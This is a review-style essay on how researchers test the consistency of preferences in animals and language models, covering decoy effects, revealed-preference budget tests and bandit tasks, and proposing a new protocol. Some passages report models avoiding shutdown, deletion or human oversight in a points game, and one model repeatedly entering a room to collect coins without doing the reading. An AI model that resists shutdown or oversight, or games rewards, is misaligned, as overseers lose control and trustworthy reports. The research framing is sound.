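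Scoring each label with a separate question and choosing the highest was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than letting Jev choose from a menu. Ties explain little of this gap, which was still about seven points when every tie received full credit. For 128 options, accuracy was 69% with separate questions and 85% with a menu.

A likely reason is that judging whether a label fits is different from judging which label fits best. Suppose a customer asks why a new card hasn't come. The broad label "card problem" and the narrower label "card not delivered" both fit. When assessing each label separately, Jev might give "card problem" a slightly higher chance of fitting because it would be correct for so many requests. When both labels are shown together, Jev can identify "card not delivered" as the better match. Separate questions prevent the comparison that causes the distortion, but they also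 remove information that helps with the answer.

Scoring each option on its own does not necessarily reduce accuracy on short menus. Kev-4B, another model that works this way, was right on 74.7% of the difficult requests with two options, compared with 72.9% for Jev. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, Kev-4B's accuracy fell to 57.8% and Jev's to 62.7%. Rajput and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with every option in the prompt. Adding a single label typically shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1, considerably more than it shifted Jev's.

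These tasks have correct answers, so they measure how much a model's judgement depends on context, not what it prefers. Some of that dependence may reflect a better understanding of the question, because the labels in a list help to define each other. If "delivery estimate" joins the list, "card not delivered" probably has a narrower meaning. An unrelated news topic does little to clarify the other labels, so its effect is harder to justify. A preference test also has no accuracy score that an experimenter could use to check whether separate ratings have lost information. Ford and colleagues found that models often gave inconsistent amounts when they priced items separately and then compared them directly, so separate ratings can't simply replace choices from a menu.

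### Earlier tests with real decoys

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of language models with true decoys. It examined whether instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, makes a model more susceptible to them. The researchers asked models to choose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties that differed in price and quality. They subtracted the target's share of choices without a decoy from its share with one, so any reliable positive score shows that the model's choices violate regularity.

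| Models, before and after tuning | Decoy for the expensive option | Decoy for the cheap option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and DaVinci-003 | −15 points, then −2 | −17 points, then +8 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | +2, then −18 | −15, then +20 |
| Mistral 7B and Mistral Instruct | +3, then +24 | −5, then −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies the bias. Five of the six scores rose, but zero is the wrong baseline for some of them. The original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. Because the researchers showed the options in every order, a model that always chose the last one would pick the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of −17 points. A model choosing at random would score the same. Part of GPT-3's rise may therefore mean only that the tuned version had begun to respond to the products.

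Flan-T5's score of −18 has a different cause. It chose the expensive option almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could hardly increase that share. The capuchin experiments had the same problem when a monkey strongly preferred one food. The effect was clearest in GPT-4 when it was tested after seeing one example of the answer format. Adding a decoy then raised the expensive option's share by 38 points.

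Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, designed a more balanced choice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a recruiter choosing between candidates for six jobs. In one example, the first nurse had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the second had six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care. The researchers told the models that the two skills were equally important. A third nurse, the decoy, had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, so she was worse than the first nurse on both skills but better than the second on patient care.

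The decoy raised the target's chance of being hired in every job for both models, except when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer. Valkanova and Yordanov presented the candidates in all six orders, so a fixed position bias can't explain the result. A detailed warning about decoys didn't reduce the effect on average, although it reduced or reversed the effect in some of GPT-4's choices. The researchers point out that an applicant could exploit an AI recruiter by sending a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

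Valkanova and Yordanov also tried candidates who were worse than both of the others, and these had little influence. In the portfolio experiment, an option of that kind changed the odds substantially. Both results may be right, because the experiments used different models and Valkanova and Yordanov measured changes in probability, not odds. When a model is nearly certain, a large change in the odds can be a tiny change in probability.

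### Can an extra option tell the model something?

True decoy tests of models released in 2026 are hard to find. Buchanan and Foster used a third option that was worse than both originals, and they didn't test reasoning models. Rajput and colleagues list decoy designs as future work. We therefore don't know whether the newest models still respond to decoys as GPT-4 did.

Better reasoning might help a model notice that a decoy is irrelevant, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. Position bias is a different fault from a decoy effect, so this result doesn't show whether better reasoning would reduce decoy effects.

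The closest evidence from newer models comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which changed the buyer's situation instead of the menu. Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Some prompts implied that the purchase was for pleasure, and others that it was for practical reasons. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was for pleasure. The most capable models remained highly sensitive to these cues, and reasoning sometimes increased this sensitivity.

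Much of this could be good advice, because the models may have been using the cues partly as information about what the buyer wanted. A buyer who wants a treat has given a reason to spend more, and that cue had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248% compared with an ordinary purchase. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account is a much weaker reason, especially when the buyer keeps any unspent balance. It had the smallest effect, though premium choices still rose by 36%.

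We might expect a buyer's wish for pleasure to make price matter less and quality matter more. Sun and colleagues checked this in ten models. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, and in 12% price mattered more and quality less. Most models leaned towards the premium product without consistently changing how they traded price against quality.

The options on a menu can carry information, as in the foraging model in which one food signals what the animal can eat later. Someone who asks a model to choose between laptops at £600 and £900, and then adds one at £2,500, has revealed something about their budget. The model could reasonably recommend the £600 laptop before the addition and the £900 one after it.

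This defence is weaker for the experiments above. The portfolio prompt described the investment as the model's own, so the third portfolio could not reveal a client's taste for risk. In the hiring study, the prompt had already fixed the importance of the two skills. If the extra nurse suggested that patient-care experience was common among the applicants, that would be a reason to value the rarer skill and hire the nurse who had more of it, but the models shifted towards the nurse with more patient-care experience.

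Whether a shift caused by a decoy is a fault also depends on the model's job. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a test of "digital twins", language models that stand in for particular consumers. The test used products invented for the study so that they couldn't have appeared in the models' training data. If a decoy changes a consumer's choice, it should change an accurate twin's choice in the same way. But the same shift could be a fault in a model choosing on a client's behalf.

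An experiment could test whether the third laptop affects the model's choice by revealing something about the buyer or by changing how the other two compare. The prompt could state the buyer's budget and priorities whether or not the third laptop is listed, or say that a computer program picked the third laptop at random. If the extra option matters only because it reveals something about the buyer, its effect should disappear in both cases. If the effect persists, the model is probably valuing each laptop relative to the others on the list. The warning in the hiring study doesn't answer this question, because it described decoys in general and not where the third candidate came from.

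## Prices and costs: budget and trade-off tests in animals and language models

Consistent choices rank options, but they don't show how much of one option a subject would give up to get another. To measure that, an experimenter has to put a price on an option and vary it. If a subject takes A over B when A costs three coins more, but switches to B when A costs five more, then A is worth between three and five coins more to it than B.

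Changing a price also exposes position bias, because a language model that always picks the option shown first will keep picking it even when its price rises tenfold.

### How a budget test works

In a budget test, the subject divides an income between two or more goods. For example, a shopper might have 12 coins a day to spend on apples and bags of nuts. The experimenter changes the prices, and often the income, and checks whether the purchases contradict one another.

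| | Apple | Bag of nuts | Purchase | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 coin | 2 coins | 2 apples, 5 bags | 9 coins |
| Tuesday | 2 coins | 1 coin | 5 apples, 2 bags | 9 coins |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and kept three coins. So it seems to prefer Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. These purchases form a two-step preference cycle.

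Economists say that basket A is revealed preferred to basket B if the chooser bought A when B was also affordable. If A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is also revealed preferred to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if A is revealed preferred to C, the chooser never buys C when A would have cost less.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function makes every purchase the best one the chooser could afford. The theorem assumes that the chooser would always prefer a little more of something, because a chooser indifferent to everything could buy anything without contradicting itself. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem works in both directions. If a subject's purchases satisfy GARP, no further analysis of them can show that it wasn't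 maximising a utility function.

The theorem also turns the check into a set of inequalities that a computer can solve. Each purchase t needs a number u(t) for its utility and a positive number λ(t) for the value of one more coin. For every pair of purchases s and t, these must satisfy

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of s − cost of t)

with both costs at the prices the chooser faced when it bought t. In the example, Tuesday's basket costs three coins less than Monday's at Monday's prices, so it must have the lower utility. At Tuesday's prices, Monday's basket costs three coins less, so Monday's must have the lower utility. No numbers satisfy both conditions.

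A single small inconsistency violates GARP, so researchers also measure how serious the violations are. To calculate Afriat's efficiency index, they multiply every budget by the same fraction before working out what the chooser could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper's rejected baskets cost 9 of the 12 coins, so its score is 0.75. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

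The index can be 1 even when the purchases break GARP. Suppose the shopper had bought four apples and four bags on Tuesday. That basket would have cost exactly 12 coins on Monday, when the shopper chose something else. Monday's basket would have cost nine coins on Tuesday. These purchases break GARP, but shrinking the budgets by a tiny amount makes the four-and-four basket unaffordable on Monday, so the score is 1. Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range.

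### Rats and pigeons on a budget

In the 1970s the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and their colleagues began giving laboratory animals budgets, with prices set in work rather than money. Their 1975 paper, *Experimental Studies of Consumer Demand Behavior Using Laboratory Animals*, reports that the animals consumed more of a good when its price fell and less when its price rose. But large changes in the prices of essential goods severely disrupted their behaviour.

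When the price of a good rises, an animal may buy less of it only because the increase has made the animal poorer. To rule this out, an experimenter can raise the animal's income until it can just afford its old purchases at the new prices. Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found in *Demand curves for animal consumers* that animals bought less of a good at higher prices with or without this extra income.

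*The Effects of Price Changes on Alcohol Consumption in Alcohol-Experienced Rats* (Sarbaum, Polachek and Spear, 1999) describes a later use of the method, in which each rat had two levers that delivered drops of different drinks. The number of presses allowed in a session was the rat's budget, and the size of the drops set the prices. In one daily session, a rat had 80 presses to divide between strawberry-flavoured and orange-flavoured sugar water. The researchers later doubled the size of the orange drops, which halved the price of the orange drink, and cut the budget to 73 presses, just enough to buy the old mixture.

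| | Strawberry | Orange | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average intake before | 3.21 ml | 0.79 ml | 80 presses | 72 presses |
| Average intake after | 1.67 ml | 3.96 ml | 113 presses | 73 presses |

Sarbaum and colleagues studied how strongly rats respond to prices. They didn't test GARP, but their averages allow a check with two budgets. After the budget changed, the rats could still have chosen their old mixture but chose a new one. The new mixture had been outside their earlier budget, so the two choices don't contradict each other.

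This test was easy to pass. The rat would have failed only if it had used seven or fewer of its 73 presses on orange, which would have meant getting less orange than before even though each press now yielded twice as much. A rat that divided its presses at random would pass about 90% of the time.

In the other daily session, one of the drinks contained alcohol. When its price doubled relative to the other drink's, the same rat hardly changed how it divided its presses. It used an average of 71 of 80 presses on the alcoholic drink before the change and 66 of 76 after. These averages also pass the consistency check. A chooser can therefore be consistent whether it responds strongly to prices or barely at all, so researchers need to measure both consistency and responsiveness to price.

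*Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior*, by Kagel and Battalio (1980), describes a test in which the two goods were food and rest. Four pigeons first worked for food at a fixed wage. The researchers then gave each bird half its usual food for free and halved the wage, so that a bird doing the same work would get as much food as before.

Suppose a pigeon had been making 4,000 responses for 100 meals. After the change, it would get 50 free meals and one more for every 80 responses, so 4,000 responses would still bring it 100 meals. If it now made 4,800 responses for 110 meals, its choices would be inconsistent, because it had earlier turned down 120 meals for the same work. All four pigeons' choices were consistent with their earlier ones.

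Kagel and Battalio got similar results at other wages, except the highest. At that wage, either the birds' behaviour was unstable or experiencing the wage had changed their preferences. Distinguishing between these explanations was slow because each data point took about three months or more to collect.

### Monkeys trading one drink for another

Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, directly measured how much of one liquid a monkey would give up to get more of another. Two rhesus macaques used a touchscreen to choose between bundles of the same two liquids in set amounts. The researchers kept one bundle fixed and added 0.1 millilitres of a liquid such as grape juice to the other. They then varied the blackcurrant juice in that second bundle to find the amount at which the monkey chose each bundle half the time. One monkey would give up about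 0.2 millilitres of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 millilitres of grape juice, while the other would give up only about 0.05 millilitres of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 millilitres of water.

The team repeated this procedure to draw curves through bundles that a monkey liked equally. No two curves for the same pair of liquids crossed. If two had crossed, the monkey would have liked the bundle at the crossing as much as the bundles on both curves, even though some bundles on one curve contained more of both liquids than some on the other. The curves predicted 228 new points of indifference with an average error of 0.02 to 0.04 millilitres.

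The monkeys' exchange rates depended on their condition, as a starling's preferences depend on its hunger. After drinking 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice, the monkeys would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice.

In the most demanding of three tests of transitivity, the monkeys' average violation rates ranged from 0.4% to 8.5% of trials. They generally went against their simpler preferences more often, in 2.4% to 17.1% of trials, so occasional slips may account for many of the violations. The researchers also calculated a version of Afriat's index, with scores from 0.83 to 1. The monkeys had no budget to spend, so the researchers treated a line through two bundles as a budget line. The scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those from a budget test.

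The monkeys' favourite of two bundles also remained their favourite when a third was added. This test was less demanding than a decoy experiment because the favourite was clearly better than both of the others. It examined only which bundle the monkeys preferred most, not whether the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other stayed the same.

### Budget tests on language models

Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget tests in 2023 on four subjects, which were risk, time, social preferences and food. Its average efficiency score was above 0.997 on all four, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. A score of 0.997 means that shrinking the budgets by 0.3% is enough to remove every contradiction between the choices.

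GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The tasks also had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which makes consistency easier. With few budgets, even careless choices rarely contradict each other. In the earlier example of the shopper with two budgets, the purchases contradict each other only if the shopper spends less than a third of its income on the cheaper good on both days. A shopper that divided its coins at random would do so one time in nine, so it would pass 89% of the time. With ten separate pairs of budgets like these, it would pass every pair only 31% of the time, and it would fail even more often if budgets from different pairs were also compared. If the experimenter changed only the income, a shopper that spent everything could never fail.

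Having only two goods also limits which violations can occur, because any cycle through three or more budgets then contains a direct contradiction between two of them. An experimenter needs at least three goods to detect choosers whose purchases are consistent across every pair of budgets but form a longer cycle, as the jays' choices did.

A perfect score can also come from a simple rule. A program that always spent half its income on each good would score 1, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. So would a program that bought only the cheaper good. Researchers would need to know whether a model was following such a rule before interpreting a high score as evidence of its preferences.

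Andrews also cites more recent studies. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist, made it substantially less consistent. Seror (2024) extended the test to moral choices and found that models differed in what they chose. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) found that training a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied GARP made it better at predicting what consumers would buy. Andrews found no study that had applied the corresponding test for choices under uncertainty, which checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function can together explain a model's investments.

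Andrews proposes using scores like these in training to penalize inconsistent choices, but warns that consistency doesn't make a model's goals good. A model that put a client's whole pension into the riskiest shares available, whatever they cost, could satisfy GARP perfectly.

### Giving something up to avoid harm

Animal welfare researchers use a related test, in which an animal must give up something it wants in order to avoid harm. In a 2008 experiment by Millsopp and Laming, goldfish received electric shocks in the part of the tank where they fed. The fish fed there less as the shocks became stronger, but more when they had gone longer without food. A fixed reflex would depend on the shock but not on hunger, so the fish seem to have weighed the shock against their need for food.

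Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tried a verbal version of the test on eight language models. Keeling and colleagues (2024) had told models that certain moves in a game would bring pain or pleasure, and Mikaelson and colleagues replaced these with outcomes that might matter to an AI system. A model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 for that many points, and was told to maximise its points. But picking 3 would also bring a penalty, at a stated level from 0 (none) to 10. The five penalties were less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight and a chance of deletion. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2.

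Each model answered 50 times at each level. The researchers counted a combination of model and outcome as a coherent trade-off if the choices changed significantly, substantially, and always in the same direction as the level rose. Of the 48 combinations, five met this standard, 17 showed what the researchers call weak trade-offs, and 26 showed no trade-off.

| Model | Outcome | How choices changed |
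|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | restricted capabilities | gradually |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | deletion | sharp switch |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | deletion | sharp switch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | deletion | sharp switch |
| GPT-4o | less computing power | sharp switch |

The requirement for a steady direction was very strict for samples of this size. Suppose a model's true rate of picking 3 fell evenly from 75% to 25% over the ten steps. With 50 answers per level, about a quarter of the steps would appear to go the wrong way by chance, so the model would almost never qualify. Some of the "weak" cases were large changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices varied by the full 100 percentage points as the threat of restricted capabilities increased, but Mikaelson and colleagues classed the pattern as unstable.

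The 26 combinations with no trade-off aren't necessarily inconsistent either. In 14 of them, the model's choices didn't vary between levels. A model that always picks 3 may be following the instruction to maximise points. Its choices fit a ranking in which three points outweigh every penalty tested, just as the rat's choices were consistent when it kept choosing the alcoholic drink.

Level 0 was a useful control because picking 3 carried no penalty there. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers about shutdown implies that the model picked 3 only about 10% of the time even at that level. It may have been responding to the word "shutdown" more than to the threat.

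Claude Opus 4.1 switched away from 3 between levels 0 and 1, so it accepted no risk of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched between levels 4 and 5, when the chance of deletion reached about 50%. Sonnet's answers look more like a trade-off, but the experiment never changed the number of points. If picking 3 had been worth 30 points, a model weighing points against deletion might have accepted a greater risk, while one with a fixed rule would have switched at the same level.

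A model might also avoid a penalty only because the penalty would reduce its score in later rounds. To test this, the researchers added a sentence saying that the round was the last. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was then no longer significant, which they take as the clearest support for this explanation. But the estimated slope barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, and the new test had only ten answers per level instead of 50. The smaller sample can explain most of the loss of significance.

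### Coins that buy nothing

The threats in that game were never carried out. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) made the consequences more immediate by letting three Claude models move between four virtual rooms, where they could read and answer letters. One room had letters on topics the model had earlier said it would like to discuss. The others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism.

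Each model had ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, the rooms were free. In the second, after reading four letters, the model had to pay 20 coins to enter the room with its preferred topics and 2 coins to enter the room with criticism. It had 200 coins to spend. In the third, the model earned 2 coins for entering the room with its preferred topics and 20 for entering the room with criticism. The table shows the share of letters read that were on preferred topics.

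| Model | Free entry | Paid entry | Rewarded entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

With free entry, the two Claude 4 models behaved in line with their stated preferences. Sonnet 3.7 was close to an even split of 25%, so it showed almost no preference. Opus 4 read more letters on its preferred topics than on any other in all three conditions. When entry earned coins, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 read the most letters in the room containing criticism.

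Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share indicates a strong preference when the room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. Their argument would be more convincing if the models could have bought something else with the coins or had been given a reason to save them. A single payment also gave access to all 20 letters in a room, so 200 coins could cover far more reading than the models did. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

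The rewards had a similar flaw, because a model earned them for entering a room even if it read nothing there. Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly entered and left the room with criticism, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in a ten-minute session. This shows that the offer of coins changed its behaviour, but not that it would read hostile letters to earn them.

The preferred room always had the highest price when entry cost coins and the lowest reward when entry earned them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the prices from the disruption of introducing money. Charging the same price for every room would measure that disruption, and trying several prices would show how quickly a model moved away from its preferred topics as the price rose.

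### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's preferences guide its behaviour, it might work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models on four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese.

The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility scale to its choices. The scales correctly predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to fit them. Each model then wrote entries for a competition under two versions of a prompt. If its entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models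 compared the two texts without knowing which outcome went with which text.

The preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Across all of them, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Each combination had about 300 comparisons, so the preferred side would have needed to win around 59% to count as a reliable improvement. Small effects in particular models are therefore still possible, but the overall average makes a large effect unlikely.

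Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, so the models could write better and the judges could tell.

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won | Reliable improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred instead of less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urging the model to perform well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models also responded to some consequences of winning. When a win would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes the models had probably been trained to oppose, so this effect may reflect safety training more than the rankings the models' choices revealed.

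Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model in other settings. Their result supports this, but the preferences could still be real, because a conscientious writer might prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both. The pigeons had to give up rest to earn more food, whereas nobody has shown that a language model gives up anything it values by writing a better essay. A closer equivalent to the pigeon experiment would let the model choose between a short task that funds a less preferred outcome and a longer one that funds its favourite. Researchers could then lengthen the second task until the model stopped choosing it.

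## How to design an animal-style choice experiment for an AI system

Researchers ask the same questions about consistency in animals and in language models, but they set up the choices very differently. The table compares six of the experiments.

| Experiment | How the subject learns the options | What counts as an individual | What can change its state | Control of position | Treatment of noise |
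|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waite's gray jays | Sees the raisins and enters the tubes | One bird | A growing food store, changing wariness | Sides swapped after every visit | Separate tests for each pair, later the mixture model |
| Starlings of Schuck-Paim and colleagues | Pecks each key and waits for the food | One bird | Food eaten during the session | Random sides | Average choice rates |
| Llama models choosing gambles | Reads a description | One model with one wording | Only the prompt | Both orders, pooled | Weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model |
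| *Utility Engineering* | Reads a description | One model | Only the prompt | Both orders, averaged | Independent noise, different for each outcome |
| *AI Revealed Preferences* | Reads both tasks, then does the one it chose | One model | Only the prompt | Random order, with a bias term in the fitted scale | Independent noise |
| Tagliabue and Dung | Tours four rooms and samples the letters | One model, over ten sessions | Everything it has done in the session | Rooms shuffled each session | Averages over sessions |

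AI choice experiments differ from animal ones mainly in how the subject learns about its options. An animal has to try them, while most language models only read about them. Even the models that had to carry out their chosen task chose it from a written description. Tagliabue and Dung came closer to animal practice. Before each session, their model visited every room and read the first 25 words of each letter, much as a starling sampled each key in its no-choice trials.

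A model's choices can depend on whether it reads a description of the options or sees their past results. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models the same gambles both as descriptions, such as a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing, and as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose in much the same way in both cases, but the choices of conversational models changed a great deal. For conversational models at least, a preference among described options may not hold for options they know from results.

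### Values learned in pairs

Learning from results can also make a system's choices look irrational. Suppose four options give rewards of 10, 8, 3 and 1, and a learner only ever sees 10 paired with 8, and 3 paired with 1. When later offered 8 or 3, it will choose 8 if it remembers the amounts. If it remembers only which option was better in each pair, it will choose 3, because 3 was the better option in its pair and 8 was not.

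The second learner would pass the consistency tests. It ranks the options with payoffs of 10 and 3 equally at the top and those with payoffs of 8 and 1 equally at the bottom, so its preferences are transitive and a utility function can represent them. An experimenter would have to know the payoffs to see that the ranking is wrong.

Bumblebees can prefer a worse flower if it was the better of its training pair. In *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options when comparing memories*, Solvi, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained 40 bees on two pairs of coloured flowers, one with 45% and 30% sugar solution and the other with 15% and 10%. When the bees later chose between the 30% and 15% flowers, they preferred the 15% one. In another experiment, bees had no preference between a 45% flower and a 30% flower that had each been the better of its pair.

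Solvi and colleagues listed seven strategies the bees might be using and worked out what each predicted for three tests. Only memory for rank fitted all three results. The first experiment alone could not have identified the bees' strategy, because five of the seven predicted its result.

Starlings seem to remember both how an option ranked against its alternatives and how long it took to deliver food. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) describes a test in which starlings chose between a key that delivered food after 10 seconds and one that took 14. The birds had learned about the two keys in different settings. The slower key had been the better option in its setting, and the faster key had been the worse option in its own. The birds showed no preference, although they preferred the faster key when they had learned about both in the same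 setting.

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) ran this kind of test with slot machines described in text. They grouped eight machines into four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose from each pair five times, and each prompt listed what both machines had paid in every earlier round. The researchers then offered new pairs without feedback. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine over the $18 machine in only 17% of 30 runs.

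| Change to the prompt | Runs in which GPT-4 Turbo chose $21 over $18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Stating how much more one machine paid than the other in each round | 3% |
| Listing each payoff on a separate line, without round numbers | 87% |
| Asking for an estimate of each machine's payoff first | 97% |

The model took some account of the amounts, since it chose $27 over $18 in 80% of runs. Its majority choices on all six pairs where rank and amount favored different machines fit a single ranking, so they would have passed a transitivity test. They are what we'd expect if the model added more than $3 but less than $9 to a machine's value for having won its original pair.

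*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) is a larger study that covered five tasks and four models in 1,200 runs. The bias was significant in two of the five tasks when the models saw a plain list of payoffs, and in four when the list also compared the payoffs in each round. Adding those comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on new pairs from 77% to 73%. The bias also appeared in Gemma 7B, which was trained only to predict text, so later training to follow instructions can't be its only cause.

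These models date from 2023 and 2024 and answered without reasoning first. A reasoning model may estimate the payoffs without being asked, which would probably remove the bias. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on 30 items that test for human biases and found no reliable difference in the size of the bias. Current models therefore need their own test. The slot-machine task is also easier than the bee's, because the model can see every past payoff and doesn't have to remember them.

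### Names, streaks and recent outcomes

An option's name can also mislead a language model. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had models choose repeatedly among three fields with different crop yields. Scores ran from 0 (always choosing the best field) to 1 (always choosing the worst). OLMo 3.1 32B scored 0.47 when the fields had random names such as "f4tjo5". It scored 0.03 when the best field was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and 0.91 when the researchers swapped those two names. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored between 0.15 and 0.17 in all three cases, so models differ widely in how much names affect them.

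A small initial bias can also become a habit. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had three models choose between two planets that each yielded gold on 25% of visits. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 choices, and each prompt included the run's earlier results. The models almost always started with Planet X. At the least random setting, in 90% to 97% of runs, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time. The prompt always named X first, so we can't tell whether the initial bias was towards the letter or the position.

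Averaging over runs hides this habit. At one setting, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time overall, as an indifferent system would, but the standard deviation of its choice rate between runs was 0.45, compared with the 0.05 expected if its choices had been independent. The variance was therefore 81 times as large, so DeepSeek's 20,000 choices gave an estimate of its overall preference about as precise as 250 independent choices would.

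AI systems can also give too much weight to recent results. In Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, two models made 100 choices in each run and saw what both options had paid after each choice. They picked the option that had just paid more on 78% to 91% of trials, depending on the model and how the history was presented, compared with 67% for people. The presentation made a large difference in one task, where one option never paid less than the other. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose that option 96% of the time when each prompt contained a written summary of all past rounds, but 67% of the time when the same results were spread through an ordinary chat.

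### A proposed protocol

The following protocol is a proposal based on the animal and AI experiments, not an established method. It tests whether a model has consistent preferences among kinds of work by letting the model draw tasks from three sources. Source A gives short, tedious tasks, source C gives long, mostly creative tasks, and source B gives tasks between the two in length and tedium. As with Waite's tubes, each step along the chain involves a small trade-off, here between length and tedium, and these trade-offs could produce a cycle of preferences. A fourth source, D, gives tasks slightly longer and slightly more tedious than B's, so it can serve as a decoy.

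1. Let the model learn the options by doing the tasks. In each run, give the sources new random names and have the model complete the same number of tasks from each, in shuffled order. If the sources appear in pairs during learning, use every pair equally often. In the earlier example, 10 would then win all three of its pairings, 8 would win two, 3 would win one and 1 would win none. Even a learner that counted only wins would choose 8 over 3. A separate set of runs with fixed pairs can measure how much the pairing matters.

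2. Check what the model has learned. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) points out that a poor choice can come from a wrong belief about the situation as well as from a preference. Ask one copy of the model what each source provides, and have other copies choose between sources that differ in only one respect. Schuck-Paim and colleagues did something similar when they confirmed that each of six starlings preferred the larger of two amounts of food. This step also shows whether D is a decoy for this model, which it won't be if the model likes long or tedious tasks.

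3. Save the record of the learning phase and start each test choice from a fresh copy of it. Test all six pairs and all four triples. Have the model carry out the task it chooses, then discard that copy. No animal researcher can do this. A jay's fiftieth visit to the tubes came after 49 others, whereas every choice by the model can start from the same point.

4. Swap positions. Show each pair in both orders and each triple in all six, equally often, and keep the results for each order separate. The slot-machine experiments show why this matters. In the model of learning that Hayes and colleagues fitted in 2025, the average position bias was large enough for the first of two equally valued machines to win about 76% of the time.

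5. Vary the wording of the question, using versions written before the experiment starts.

6. Hold the conversation history fixed, then vary it deliberately. In one condition, the model might do 20 more tedious tasks just before the choice. In another, it might do 20 creative ones, and in a third it might read unrelated text of the same length. This is the closest counterpart to changing an animal's hunger. The history should also vary during learning in some runs, because state-dependent valuation can arise then too. Compare pairs with triples only within the same history.

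7. Fit the independent-noise model, the mixture model and a cyclic model to each condition before averaging, since averaging can create a ranking that appears in no condition. One cyclic model is a rule that takes the shorter task unless the other is much less tedious.

8. Run the whole analysis on choosers whose preferences are already known. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training a model to follow a chosen utility function for risk, and the same method could produce a model with a known ranking of tasks. Simulated choosers are cheaper. Hayes and colleagues simulated data from eight models of learning and checked how often their analysis identified the right one. It did so 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were simpler models that treated relative value correctly.

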